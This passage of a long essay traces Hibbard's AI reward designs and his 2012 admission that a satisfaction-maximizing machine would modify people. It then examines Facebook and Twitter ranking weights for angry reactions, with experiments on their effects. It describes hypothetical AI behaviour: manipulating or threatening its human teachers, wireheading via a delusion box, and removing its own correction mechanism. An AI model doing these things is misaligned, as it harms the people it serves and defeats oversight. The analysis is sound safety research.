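The ratings would still depend on the description, and a machine rewarded according to them gains if the description is flattering. If people do the rating, it gains by impressing them. Yudkowsky had raised this difficulty in 2008, in an online discussion with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. He argued that a machine that needs people's approval will naturally learn what they approve of, which includes successful bribes and deceptions as well as good deeds. The machine has no need to work out what people would approve of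 if they knew all the facts, because that has no effect on how they react now. Similarly, the hotel receptionist's bonus depends on which guests will press green when she asks them to, not on how they slept.

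## Hibbard's 2012 retraction: the machine would change the people

The receptionist's guests press green, but they still know they slept badly. In September 2012, Hibbard conceded that his machine would get more reward by going further and changing people to be satisfied with less.

Hibbard conceded in a note of a few paragraphs that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction "will maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans", because modified people would be easier to satisfy. He withdrew the 2001, 2004 and 2008 versions of his proposal and named a new paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, as their replacement. He still considered the claim about smiley faces an error, but called it moot now that he had admitted the real error in his own proposal.

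In 2006, Hibbard challenged Yudkowsky to criticize the strong version of the design. The fault Hibbard admitted in 2012 affects even that version, because a machine that understands people well is also good at changing them.

### Real people and sincere reports

A man might be unhappy because he has wanted for years to publish a novel and has not. A machine could help him write it. It could also remove the ambition, by brain surgery or years of skillful persuasion, and leave him content not to write. If someone then asked how his life was going, he would sincerely say that it was going very well. He would pass a lie detector test, and friends who see him every day would agree with him.

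This differs from anything the night porter and the receptionist do, because the novelist is a real person who sincerely reports that he is satisfied. A perfect recognizer would score him as satisfied because he is. The machine has changed the standard he judges his life by, so measuring his satisfaction more accurately does not help.

The error also undermines Hibbard's reason for using happiness. He had argued, as supporters of democracy do, that people are the best judges of their own interests. That is a good reason to follow their judgment only if they reach it independently, without the machine choosing what kind of judges they become.

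If asked beforehand, the novelist would be horrified by the change the machine makes to him, but afterwards he is grateful for it. The 2001 design counts only what he says afterwards.

In April 2012, in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard told Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of the Singularity Institute, that people's preferences vary with their experience and that "propaganda works". He listed this among the difficulties of turning human values into numbers, but did not yet describe it as something a machine would exploit.

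### Learners that control their own reward

In the note, Hibbard treated his error as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning and credited two earlier authors with describing that problem.

One was the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, whose 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes an ideal learner called AIXI. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to study what an extremely capable reward maximizer would do. Hutter remarked in the book and in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an article-length version of the theory, that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded by human teachers could get more reward by threatening them or playing on their psychology.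 He thought any intelligence superior to humans could manipulate them, not just AIXI.

Hutter was less worried about a machine that has no people to manipulate. It might tamper with its own reward signal, but he expected, without offering a proof, that it would resist because the long-term consequences would be bad for it, just as most people avoid hard drugs. This reasoning may not protect the teachers, because a machine that manipulates them skillfully may suffer no bad consequences. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter still included whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teachers in a list of mostly open questions.

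The other author was Daniel Dewey, who generalized the argument in *Learning What to Value* (2011). As Hibbard summarizes it, Dewey argued that reinforcement learners will modify their environments to get high scores without achieving what their designers intended. People are part of the environment, so a learner may modify them too.

Dewey's alternative was an agent he called a value learner. It starts with many candidate utility functions, which are rules that assign a number to each possible course of events, and gives each function a probability. It updates these probabilities as it gathers evidence about which function is right. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent evaluates each possible future using the utility functions it would consider probable if that future came about. It has no reward signal to seize, but if its designers let it treat whatever people later say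 they want as evidence of what is valuable, it can still gain by changing what people will say.

### The delusion box

At the same 2011 conference, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined machines that alter their own observations. Hibbard mentions them in his new paper, though not in his note. Their result helps distinguish his error from faked evidence.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a delusion box, a hypothetical device between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace its sensor readings. A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

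They also work out when the agent would use the box. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and does not use it. The agent expects a reward of at least P if it tries to use the box, because it gets 1 whenever the box exists. It expects at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) if it leaves the box alone, assuming a perfect reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For example, if r̄ is 0.5, the agent will use the box if it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

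An agent scored for reaching a goal uses the box to show itself the goal, and one scored for predicting its observations uses it to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Only an agent scored for learning about its environment avoids using the box constantly, because doing so would hide what it is trying to learn. Ring and Orseau present most of these claims as "statements" supported by "arguments", which they consider weaker than theorems.

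The delusion box automates the night porter's trick. To counter it, Hibbard proposed scoring the state of the world according to the agent's model, which combines all its observations and actions, instead of scoring the latest picture from its sensors. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) gives the example of an agent that earns a point whenever it correctly states a hidden value that keeps changing. The agent is right 99% of the time with its sensors intact and half the time with deluded sensors, so it leaves its sensors alone. The argument requires some randomness in the world, because an agent that could predict everything would not need to keep looking.

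This does not protect the novelist. His contentment is a fact about the world, so an accurate model includes it. A machine that scores the modeled world therefore has as much incentive to change him as before.

### A learner that only observes

The replacement design addresses a circular problem. A machine needs to be powerful to learn what people value, but a powerful machine is safe only if it already knows what they value. Hibbard therefore divided the work between an agent that learns but cannot act and a second agent that acts on what the first has learned.

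The first agent, which he calls π₆, receives a history h₀ of everything observed over a period that its designers choose. It then searches for the program that best explains this history:

λ(h₀) = the program q with the largest value of P(h₀ | q) × ρ(q)

P(h₀ | q) is the probability that the program q would have produced those observations. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 would produce the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The other factor, ρ(q), is 4 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so it is larger for shorter programs. A program that is two bits longer than another therefore has the higher product only if it makes the observations more than 16 times as probable.

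The winning program is a model of the world, including every person in it. To learn how people respond, π₆ needs a history in which something talks to them. Hibbard did not want π₆ to talk to people itself, so many separate agents of roughly human ability do it instead. In the book, each agent communicates with one person and not with the other agents, so that no single agent learns how society as a whole works.

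Hibbard proved that π₆ will report its model accurately and do nothing else. The history is complete before the calculation starts, so π₆ cannot improve its score by influencing the history. It also does not predict what will happen after its report, so it cannot plan to influence that either. The proof is convincing for the calculation, but it assumes that the agents that talk to people are safe.

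### Replacing the future judge with the present one

The second agent, π_m, acts in the world. It considers possible futures, scores them, and chooses the action that leads to the highest expected total. Its scores depend on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h₀ | everything observed up to the moment when the second agent starts |
| z₀ | one detailed account, consistent with h₀, of what has happened in the modeled world up to that moment |
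| z′ | one possible account that continues into the future |
| d | a person |
| h_d(z′) | how d's life goes in z′ |
| u_d(z′) | d's values at the end of z′, as a rule that scores lives from 0 to 1 |
| u_d(z₀) | d's values at the moment when the second agent starts, in the same form |
| D₀ | the list of people who are in the world at that moment |

Hibbard began with the obvious score, u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)). Here h_d(z′) is the life being judged and u_d(z′) is the judge, so the future d judges their own life. To calculate the score, the agent runs its model to the end of z′ and asks the modeled person to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. The model includes chance, so the person may give different answers, and the agent averages them, weighted by probability.

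Hibbard saw that this score repeats his old mistake. The machine's earlier actions shape the future judge, so π_m would score higher by changing each person's values until they were easy to satisfy.

He replaced it with u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′)), which uses d's present values to judge d's future life. The machine can still change what people value later, but those later values no longer count toward the score.

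The calculation becomes harder because the present person has not lived through the imagined future. Hibbard proposes running two copies of the model, one stopped at the present and the other at the end of that future, and connecting them so that the modeled present person can explore the future world in an interactive simulation and then rate it. Since the correct account z₀ of the present is uncertain, the machine averages over the possible accounts, weighting each by its probability.

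The machine then combines everyone's ratings:

score of z′ = (1 / |D₀|) × the sum of f(d's present rating of z′) over every person d in D₀

Here |D₀| is the number of people on the list. The function f rises steeply for low ratings and more gently for high ones, so it gives more weight to people who are worse off, as the 2004 design did. Hibbard again recommends a long horizon, with γ close to 1.

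He fixes the list of people for the same reason he fixes their values. Suppose ten people rate a future at 0.6 each, and the machine could create ninety new people who would rate anything at 1. If the new people counted, the average would rise from 0.6 to 0.96 without any benefit to the original ten. With D₀ fixed, creating them changes the sum only if the original ten rate a future with the new people differently.

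In the book, Hibbard describes the repair as a function of three histories. The machine learns its model from one, takes people's values from another, and uses those values to evaluate the third. In the old design, the machine took the values from the same history it was evaluating.

The paper won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper at its conference. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, wrote that people had since largely forgotten it. He also wrote that a computer could carry out the calculations in finite time in principle, but not in practice.

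### An invented example

Suppose the novelist is the only person on the list and the machine has three options. It can leave him alone, help him by finding an editor and some free time, or alter his brain so that watching the rain is enough to satisfy him. The ratings are invented.

| Option | His later self's rating | His present self's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Help him | 0.7 | 0.7 |
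| Alter him | 0.95 | 0.1 |

Under the original rule, the three options score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, so the machine chooses the last and alters him. The repaired rule lowers the last score to 0.1, so the machine helps him instead. The function f makes no difference here because, with one person, it changes the scores but not their order.

The original rule does not always favor alteration. If altering the man's brain could raise his later rating to 0.65 at most, the machine would help him under either rule. A weak machine may therefore behave well under the original rule and begin to alter people only when it becomes skilled enough at doing so. Under the repaired rule, the machine gains nothing by getting better at making altered people content.

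### Changes that people would later welcome

As a fourth option, the machine could persuade the man to study geology, which he finds mildly interesting now but would come to love. His present self rates that future at 0.6 and his later self at 0.9.

Under the repaired rule, the machine still helps him with the novel, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. It would offer the geology course only if it could not help with the novel, since 0.6 is better than leaving him alone. So the repair also rejects some changes that the person would later be very glad of. Education, friendships and unfamiliar music often bring such changes, because people learn to value them only by experiencing them.

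If the two ratings were averaged, alteration would score 0.525, help 0.7 and geology 0.75, so the machine would choose geology. But its reward would again include half of every increase in his later contentment. If it found an alteration that his present self rated at 0.6 and his later self at 0.99, it would choose that instead.

The repaired rule can still favor futures in which people change, because people have preferences about how they themselves will change. Someone who wants to become more patient, or to stop craving cigarettes, would rate a future with those changes highly. Hibbard wrote in 2019 that it is "an interesting question" how people today would value futures in which their values are changed. The design gives no general answer, since it leaves that judgment to each person's present self.

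Hibbard makes one exception to relying on the present self. In the book, the modeled parents or guardians of young children rate futures for them, because the children are not competent to do so. The exception is sensible, and in making it Hibbard concedes that a person's present judgment is sometimes a poor guide to what is good for them.

The repair also protects each person only through that person's own rating. Suppose ten people each rate the present arrangement at 0.7. Nine of them rate a future in which the machine has altered the tenth, an annoying neighbor, at 0.8, and he rates it at 0.1. The plain average rises from 0.7 to 0.73, so the machine alters him. A sufficiently curved f would prevent this, but Hibbard does not say how curved it should be. At the end of the paper, he claims only that the machine will take no unintended action that a large majority of people abhor.

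Hibbard knew that people can wish harm on each other. In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, he said the most difficult issue in learning human values was people's tendency to treat others differently according to their group. He suggested that removing such wishes might require "semantic surgery" on the values that go into the machine, without changing the people who hold those values. The 2012 formula does not include this step.

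### Reliance on a model of each person

In this design, all ratings come from the machine's models of people, because it has to compare far too many futures for real people to rate. The repair works only if these ratings match those the real people would give.

Hibbard thought this accuracy was achievable. He compared it to long-married couples finishing each other's sentences, and to translation programs, which had improved when engineers stopped writing grammatical rules and let the programs learn from large amounts of text. He preferred this approach to asking people to write down their values, which psychologists have found people do badly. In the experiments he cited, men chose the more attractive of two photographs of women, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Many of the men readily explained why they had preferred the photograph they had rejected.

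This is a good argument against written lists of values, but it also suggests that people's judgments depend on how someone presents the options. In Hibbard's design, the second agent supplies the simulation that the modeled person uses to explore the future. The simulation covers only a short interval at the end of that future, so the modeled novelist may meet a cheerful man watching the rain and never learn about the surgery. The novelist might then rate the future at 0.8 instead of 0.1, and under the repaired rule the machine would alter him.

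Hibbard acknowledged a related weakness, that the modeled person visualizes the future rather than living through it. He also admitted that human values do not meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function. In the book, he illustrated what a bad model can do with an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while drying its hair.

A machine that searches for the highest rating will tend to find the futures that its models overrate most, just as it would tend to find a recognizer's rare mistakes. In the example, the machine prefers alteration to helping only if the model overrates alteration by more than 0.6. That is a large error for any one alteration, but the machine can consider many, and one that the modeled man wrongly approves of is enough.

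### Whether updating brings the incentive back

If the machine kept the values of 2012 forever, it would eventually rule over people who no longer shared them. Near the end of the paper, Hibbard wrote that he thought it should periodically redefine its utility function to keep up with people's changing values and the birth of new people, but he warned that this could carry risks. He was confident that it should relearn its model of the world, perhaps at every time step. He acknowledged that he could not prove that the second agent avoids all unintended behavior.

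By 2015 he was more definite. In the book, he asked whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concluded that the machine "must periodically redefine its utility function". He suggested that one way to update the list of people was to let its current members decide by consensus who counts as human. The 2019 article confirms that the values in the design were not meant to be static.

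With updates, the repaired rule no longer freezes people's preferences permanently. If the novelist discovers geology by himself, the machine will help him with geology after the next update. But the machine might gain by changing him before that update, depending on how it scores the time afterwards.

If the machine scores the whole future by the person's values today, it gains nothing by altering him, because the alteration still gets 0.1 whatever he will say after the update. Hibbard designed it this way. The update is a fixed part of the machine's program, and the machine does not choose it to raise its score.

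If the machine instead scores each part of the future by the values in force at the time, the alteration gets 0.95 again and the original error is back. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes this problem in systems that maximize a reward function while they are still learning it from a person. Such a system can optimize the person's feedback, manipulating the person to influence what it learns.

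Scoring by today's values has a different drawback if the machine can predict the update. Suppose it predicts that the novelist will take up geology and that the updated machine will help him collect rocks. His present self would rate this below a life of writing. The machine can therefore score higher by removing the update from its own program, much as Soares feared that a learning machine might remove the part of itself that accepts corrections. In the book, Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. The machine could also keep the man away from geology, so it may have an incentive to prevent people from changing rather than to change them.

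Hibbard's later answer, proposed in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, was a machine that learns a model of its own calculations of future value. In the book, he presented this as a better way to keep such a machine acting as its designers intended as it develops. He did not expect a complete proof of safety there either, and suggested that designers estimate the probability of failure and make it as small as they can.

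Updating can also allow a slow change that nobody planned. Each year, time with the machine might leave the novelist slightly less ambitious and slightly easier to please, through side effects too small for the machine to have predicted. At every update, the machine starts judging its plans by his new values alone. After thirty years he may be content to watch the rain, and his earlier values, including his wish to write a novel, no longer count in the formula.

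## Social feeds ranked by emotional reactions

Hibbard never built his machine, but social networks have trained software on people's reactions for years. Their ranking systems choose which posts each user sees, largely by predicting how that user will respond. These systems are much weaker optimizers than the machine Hibbard imagined, because they can only select and order existing posts. But they do this for billions of people, and the reactions they count have included clicks on emoji for love, laughter, sadness and anger.

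Critics make three claims about these feeds. The first is that ranking favors posts that provoke reactions, even when users would rather not see them. Audits of Twitter (now X) support this, at least for political posts. The second is that publishers and politicians notice what the ranking favors and produce more of it, and many have said they do this. The third and most serious is that a ranking system learns to change its users so that they react more, as Hibbard's machine would. The audits and experiments on Facebook and X were not designed to test this third claim.

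### How the ranking works

When someone opens Facebook, the system has more than a thousand posts it could show them. According to Facebook's own account, *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), a simple model first cuts these to about 500. Larger neural networks then predict how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it, or respond in some other way. The system combines the predictions for each post into a single score and sorts the posts by score. A final pass adds variety, so that the user does not get one video after another.

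Twitter combined its predictions by multiplying and adding. In 2023 it became the first major platform to publish its formula, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In symbols, the calculation is:

score of a post = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will respond in a particular way, for example by replying. The system learns these probabilities from records of users' past behavior. Each w is the weight that people at the company chose for that response.

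Suppose a user's feed has room for one more post, either a friend's photo of her new dog or a story about a politician's expenses. The system predicts a 30% chance that the user will like the photo and a 4% chance that he will click "love". For the story, it predicts a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of "love" and a 10% chance of "angry". If a like counts 1 and each emoji counts 5, the photo scores 0.30 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.50. The story scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.60, so the feed shows the story. If the company reduces the weight of "angry" to 0, the story's score falls to 0.10 and the feed shows the photo instead.

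The predictions are the same in both cases and may be perfectly accurate. The order of posts depends on how much weight the company gives a click on the angry face.

### Facebook's emoji weights

Facebook introduced its five emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") in February 2016. At first it did not distinguish between them when choosing posts for a user's feed, according to Reuters' *Facebook Won’t Use New Emoticons to Target Users* (2016). A year later the company announced that reactions would count "a little more than Likes", with all five weighted equally. Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Reactions Now More Important Than Likes* quotes the company's explanation that leaving a reaction shows more strongly than a like that someone wants to see that type of post.

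In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in The Washington Post, from internal company documents, that Facebook gave emoji reactions such as anger five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. People were posting and talking to each other less on Facebook in 2017, and the company expected posts that drew many emoji reactions to keep them engaged. One employee warned that favoring controversial posts, including those that make users angry, could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

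The company's reasoning has an obvious weakness when the reaction is anger. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once told a user that people could click the angry face to show they disliked something. When someone followed this advice, the click was a sincere complaint and Facebook recorded it correctly, but it made Facebook more likely to show that person similar posts.

In January 2018 Facebook made a larger change. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the feed would favor posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family, and show fewer posts from publishers and businesses. Zuckerberg said research had found that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021),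 a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, adds a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually leave.

Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions". In its internal point system, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly rose in the company's tests. Users found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant ones. However, when company data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had decreased.

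Facebook first cut the weight of all emoji reactions in 2018, from five likes to four, Merrill and Oremus report. In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxic political content or low-quality news. That April, the company began to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions. By July, employees were circulating a proposal to count several of the emoji no more than a like, or not at all. Another proposal, late in the year, would have kept "love" and "sad" at four likes because they seemed safer. The company dropped the plan at the last minute to extend such measures worldwide, and the weights did not change.

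Demotion also worked less well than its designers intended. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems flagged as harmful, which was usually enough to push it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average score was a few hundred, while a few posts reached a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

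In 2020, after further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, Facebook reduced all the emoji to 1.5 likes. That September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Applied to the invented photo and story, the successive weights give these scores:

| Date | Weight of "love" | Weight of "angry" | Dog photo | Expenses story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
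| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

Company data scientists found that users' activity on Facebook did not fall after the September change, even though the company had rewarded anger for three years to keep people engaged. They also found that users were getting less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. The weight of "angry" may not account for the whole improvement, because Facebook made other changes in the same round, such as no longer counting single-character comments.

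### Facebook's defence

Facebook gave every emoji reaction the same weight and did not set out to promote anger in particular. Employees who wanted to keep this rule were wary of the company ranking some emotions above others. One pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. The worry is reasonable, because a feed that hid everything infuriating would also hide real scandals.

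The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in Facebook's defence that "love" had far more influence on the ranking because users clicked it about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The company's internal figures are consistent with that ratio, at 11 billion clicks a week on "love" and 429 million on "angry". But these totals are little help in working out which posts moved up. The weight on "angry" barely affects most posts but greatly boosts the few that get many angry reactions, and Facebook's own data scientists had identified those posts as a problem.

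Facebook also disputed its responsibility for political division. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization in some ways, and that the company had a team to find and reduce this. Lada and colleagues add that Facebook surveys users on whether a post was worth their time, and uses the answers when it combines its predictions. These are fair points, and Stone is surely right about the longer history. But Facebook's employees suspected the problem with the angry face early on and documented it in 2019, and the company did not remove it until September 2020.

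### What Twitter's ranking selected

Outside researchers could not check Facebook's internal findings, but some have audited Twitter without the company's help. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about every tweet.

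The recent tweets provide a baseline, because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any system. A ranking might still contain more angry tweets than the baseline simply because users like them, so Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the recent ones in standard deviations. A standard deviation here measures how much the answers for the recent tweets typically vary.

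| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked political tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, then, the ranking was good at getting a response even though it did a poor job of choosing what people said they wanted. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ranked feed's choices, so these results support a weaker criticism than critics of social media usually make.

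One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets shown to each person and keeping the ten that person rated highest. The resulting feed was happier and less angry. It was also less hostile, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side, including attacks on the reader's side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. People will say they want to see their opponents insulted, so asking them is not a complete solution. But the simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had already selected half of them. A platform with a larger pool might find polite opponents whom people are willing to read.

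A later study points to replies as one source of the problem. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as tradition, caring or independence, and used a language model to identify the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to express values similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to express values the user considered less important, with a correlation of −0.15. This mismatch was clear for Democrats. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero, and in a second sample it was slightly positive.

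People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies matched much less consistently, and Democrats' replies on average went slightly against their values. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, a post with a 2% chance of getting an indignant reply scores 0.54, while a post with a 50% chance of getting a like scores 0.50. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users argue with posts they object to, the system learns to show them more such posts, and they argue with those too. The researchers did not test whether this loop causes the mismatch, and their data on individual behavior contain only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

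### How publishers and politicians adapted

A ranking system can only promote angry posts that people have made. When the 2018 change began to reward comments and reshares, people who post for a living had a reason to post more of whatever drew those responses.

Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in the fall of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz report that his example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Articles about self-care and animals had trouble finding readers. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to either make bad content or accept poor results.

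Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had even changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

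Peretti's company had lost traffic after the change, and parties that run negative campaigns may want to blame an algorithm. Still, the complaint is fairly persuasive because it came from several countries and from people with different interests. The 43% rise in insults and threats that the security firm Constella Intelligence found on Spanish political pages is weaker evidence. It followed the 2017 clashes over Catalan separatism, which would have made people angrier even without Facebook. The evidence lacks a measurement that separates the effect of the ranking from the effects of other political events.

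Some people adapted in a simpler way. Until 2020, a comment of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed. The night porter does something similar with the hotel's buttons. Facebook could stop this by no longer counting full-stop comments. It is much harder to write a rule against a politician who has learned to be nasty, because the comments he provokes are genuine.

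The Twitter audit may understate the effect of ranking if creators have adapted to it. The audit compares ranked tweets with recent ones, and in that case both sets come from people who had already learned what the ranking rewards.

### Whether feeds change how people feel

In 2012 Facebook experimented on its users' moods by making the posts in some people's feeds more positive or more negative, then observing whether their own posts changed to match. The study, known as the emotional contagion experiment, raised ethical concerns when it appeared in 2014. It measured how people wrote, which is an expressed reaction. Someone whose friends all seem to be having a bad week may post more soberly out of tact, without feeling any worse.

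More recent experiments recruit volunteers and ask them how they feel. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, describes a ten-day study of 1,256 American users of X in the summer before the 2024 election. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model picked out political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behavior. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

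The participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts for a week rated it about 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, and those who saw more rated it about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that American attitudes take about three years to shift by this much. In short surveys inside the feed, also on a 100-point scale, anger was about 5 points lower with fewer hostile posts and 5 points higher with more. Sadness moved in the same directions by about 4 points. Both changes had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

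Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in how often people liked or reshared posts, or in how long they stayed. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If this holds more widely, a platform could show people much less hostility and lose very little engagement. Facebook found the same when it stopped counting the angry face.

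Other experiments have looked for changes in political opinion. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned users, 4,965 of them according to Nature Asia, to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and shifted toward conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Gauthier and colleagues describe as important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. There was no detectable effect on which party people identified with.

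Moving people the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, had little effect, probably because the ranked feed had already led them to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following these accounts after the ranking was turned off. This could also explain why earlier experiments that turned off ranking on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. By then, the ranking might already have changed whom people followed.

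That explanation doesn't fit every null result as well. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment on 23,377 users during the 2020 election. Reducing the posts they saw from like-minded sources by about a third produced no measurable change in eight political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues instead changed how hostile the posts were, which may matter more than which side they came from. Overall, a feed can affect people's feelings for a while and sometimes their opinions for longer, but the effects are modest and depend on what changes in the feed.

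### Whether the ranking system learns to change people

A system can change people without having learned to do so. Suppose a ranking system can show a woman either a recipe or a political rant today. It predicts a 50% chance that she will react to the recipe and a 40% chance that she will react to the rant. The rant would also put her in a worse mood, which would raise the chance that she reacts to whatever she sees tomorrow from 50% to 80%.

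If the system counts only today's reaction, it shows her the recipe. If it counts both days equally, it shows her the rant, which scores 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, while the recipe scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. It chooses the rant whenever tomorrow's reaction counts for more than a third as much as today's. Only a system that also counts tomorrow's reaction is rewarded for the change in her mood.

The ranking processes that Facebook and Twitter have described are closer to the short horizon. They score each post mainly by the responses it is likely to get, and give it no credit for making the user more excitable next week. Such a system can still show her the rant on a day when it scores higher. It will then learn from her angrier behavior and show her more rants, in the kind of loop that Epstein and colleagues propose. Her mood gets worse as a side effect, much as Hibbard's novelist could lose his ambition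 over many small updates.

The companies that run these systems look further ahead, however. Facebook judged its 2018 change partly by how many people came back each day. This is close to Hibbard's suggestion of rewarding a machine when people want its company. In 2020, when an employee presented a fix for the spread of false and divisive posts, Zuckerberg said Facebook would not launch it if it significantly reduced "meaningful social interactions". Suppose a company tests many sets of weights for several weeks each and keeps the one that brings people back most often. If one set brings people back by making them more irritable or more dependent on the site, the test will favor it, even if nobody at the company knows why it works.

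This could happen with current methods, and in simulations recommendation systems have learned to shift people's preferences, but that doesn't show that a real feed has done it. Gauthier and colleagues show that X's ranking changed whom people followed, but they don't show that the system promoted activists because doing so would bring more engagement later. To show that, someone would need to find a ranking system passing over the post likely to get the most engagement now in favor of one that makes the user react more in the future. Outsiders could not look for this in the code Twitter released in 2023 because, as Narayanan pointed out, it didn't include the trained models or the data on users' behavior.

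## Systems trained on smiles, laughter and tone of voice

Outsiders can seldom see what a social feed has learned, but researchers have built much smaller systems that learn from people's reactions, and published their rewards and results. Some learned from smiles, as Hibbard had suggested, and others from laughter or cheerful words in users' messages. They mostly got better reactions, though their users did not always think the systems had improved.

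### A robot tutor that watched children's faces

In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016) rewarded a robot for the expressions on preschool children's faces. The robot, Tega, is furry and about the size of a teddy bear, with an animated face on a smartphone screen. Over two months, children aged three to five in three classrooms near Boston played a Spanish vocabulary game with it. A cartoon toucan on a tablet taught the words, and the robot encouraged the child as a teammate.

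A second phone ran commercial software that scored the child's face. One score was for valence, meaning how pleasant the child's feeling seemed, from −100 to 100. The other was for engagement, from 0 to 100, which the software read from the face and not from clicks or time spent. The robot's reward combined them:

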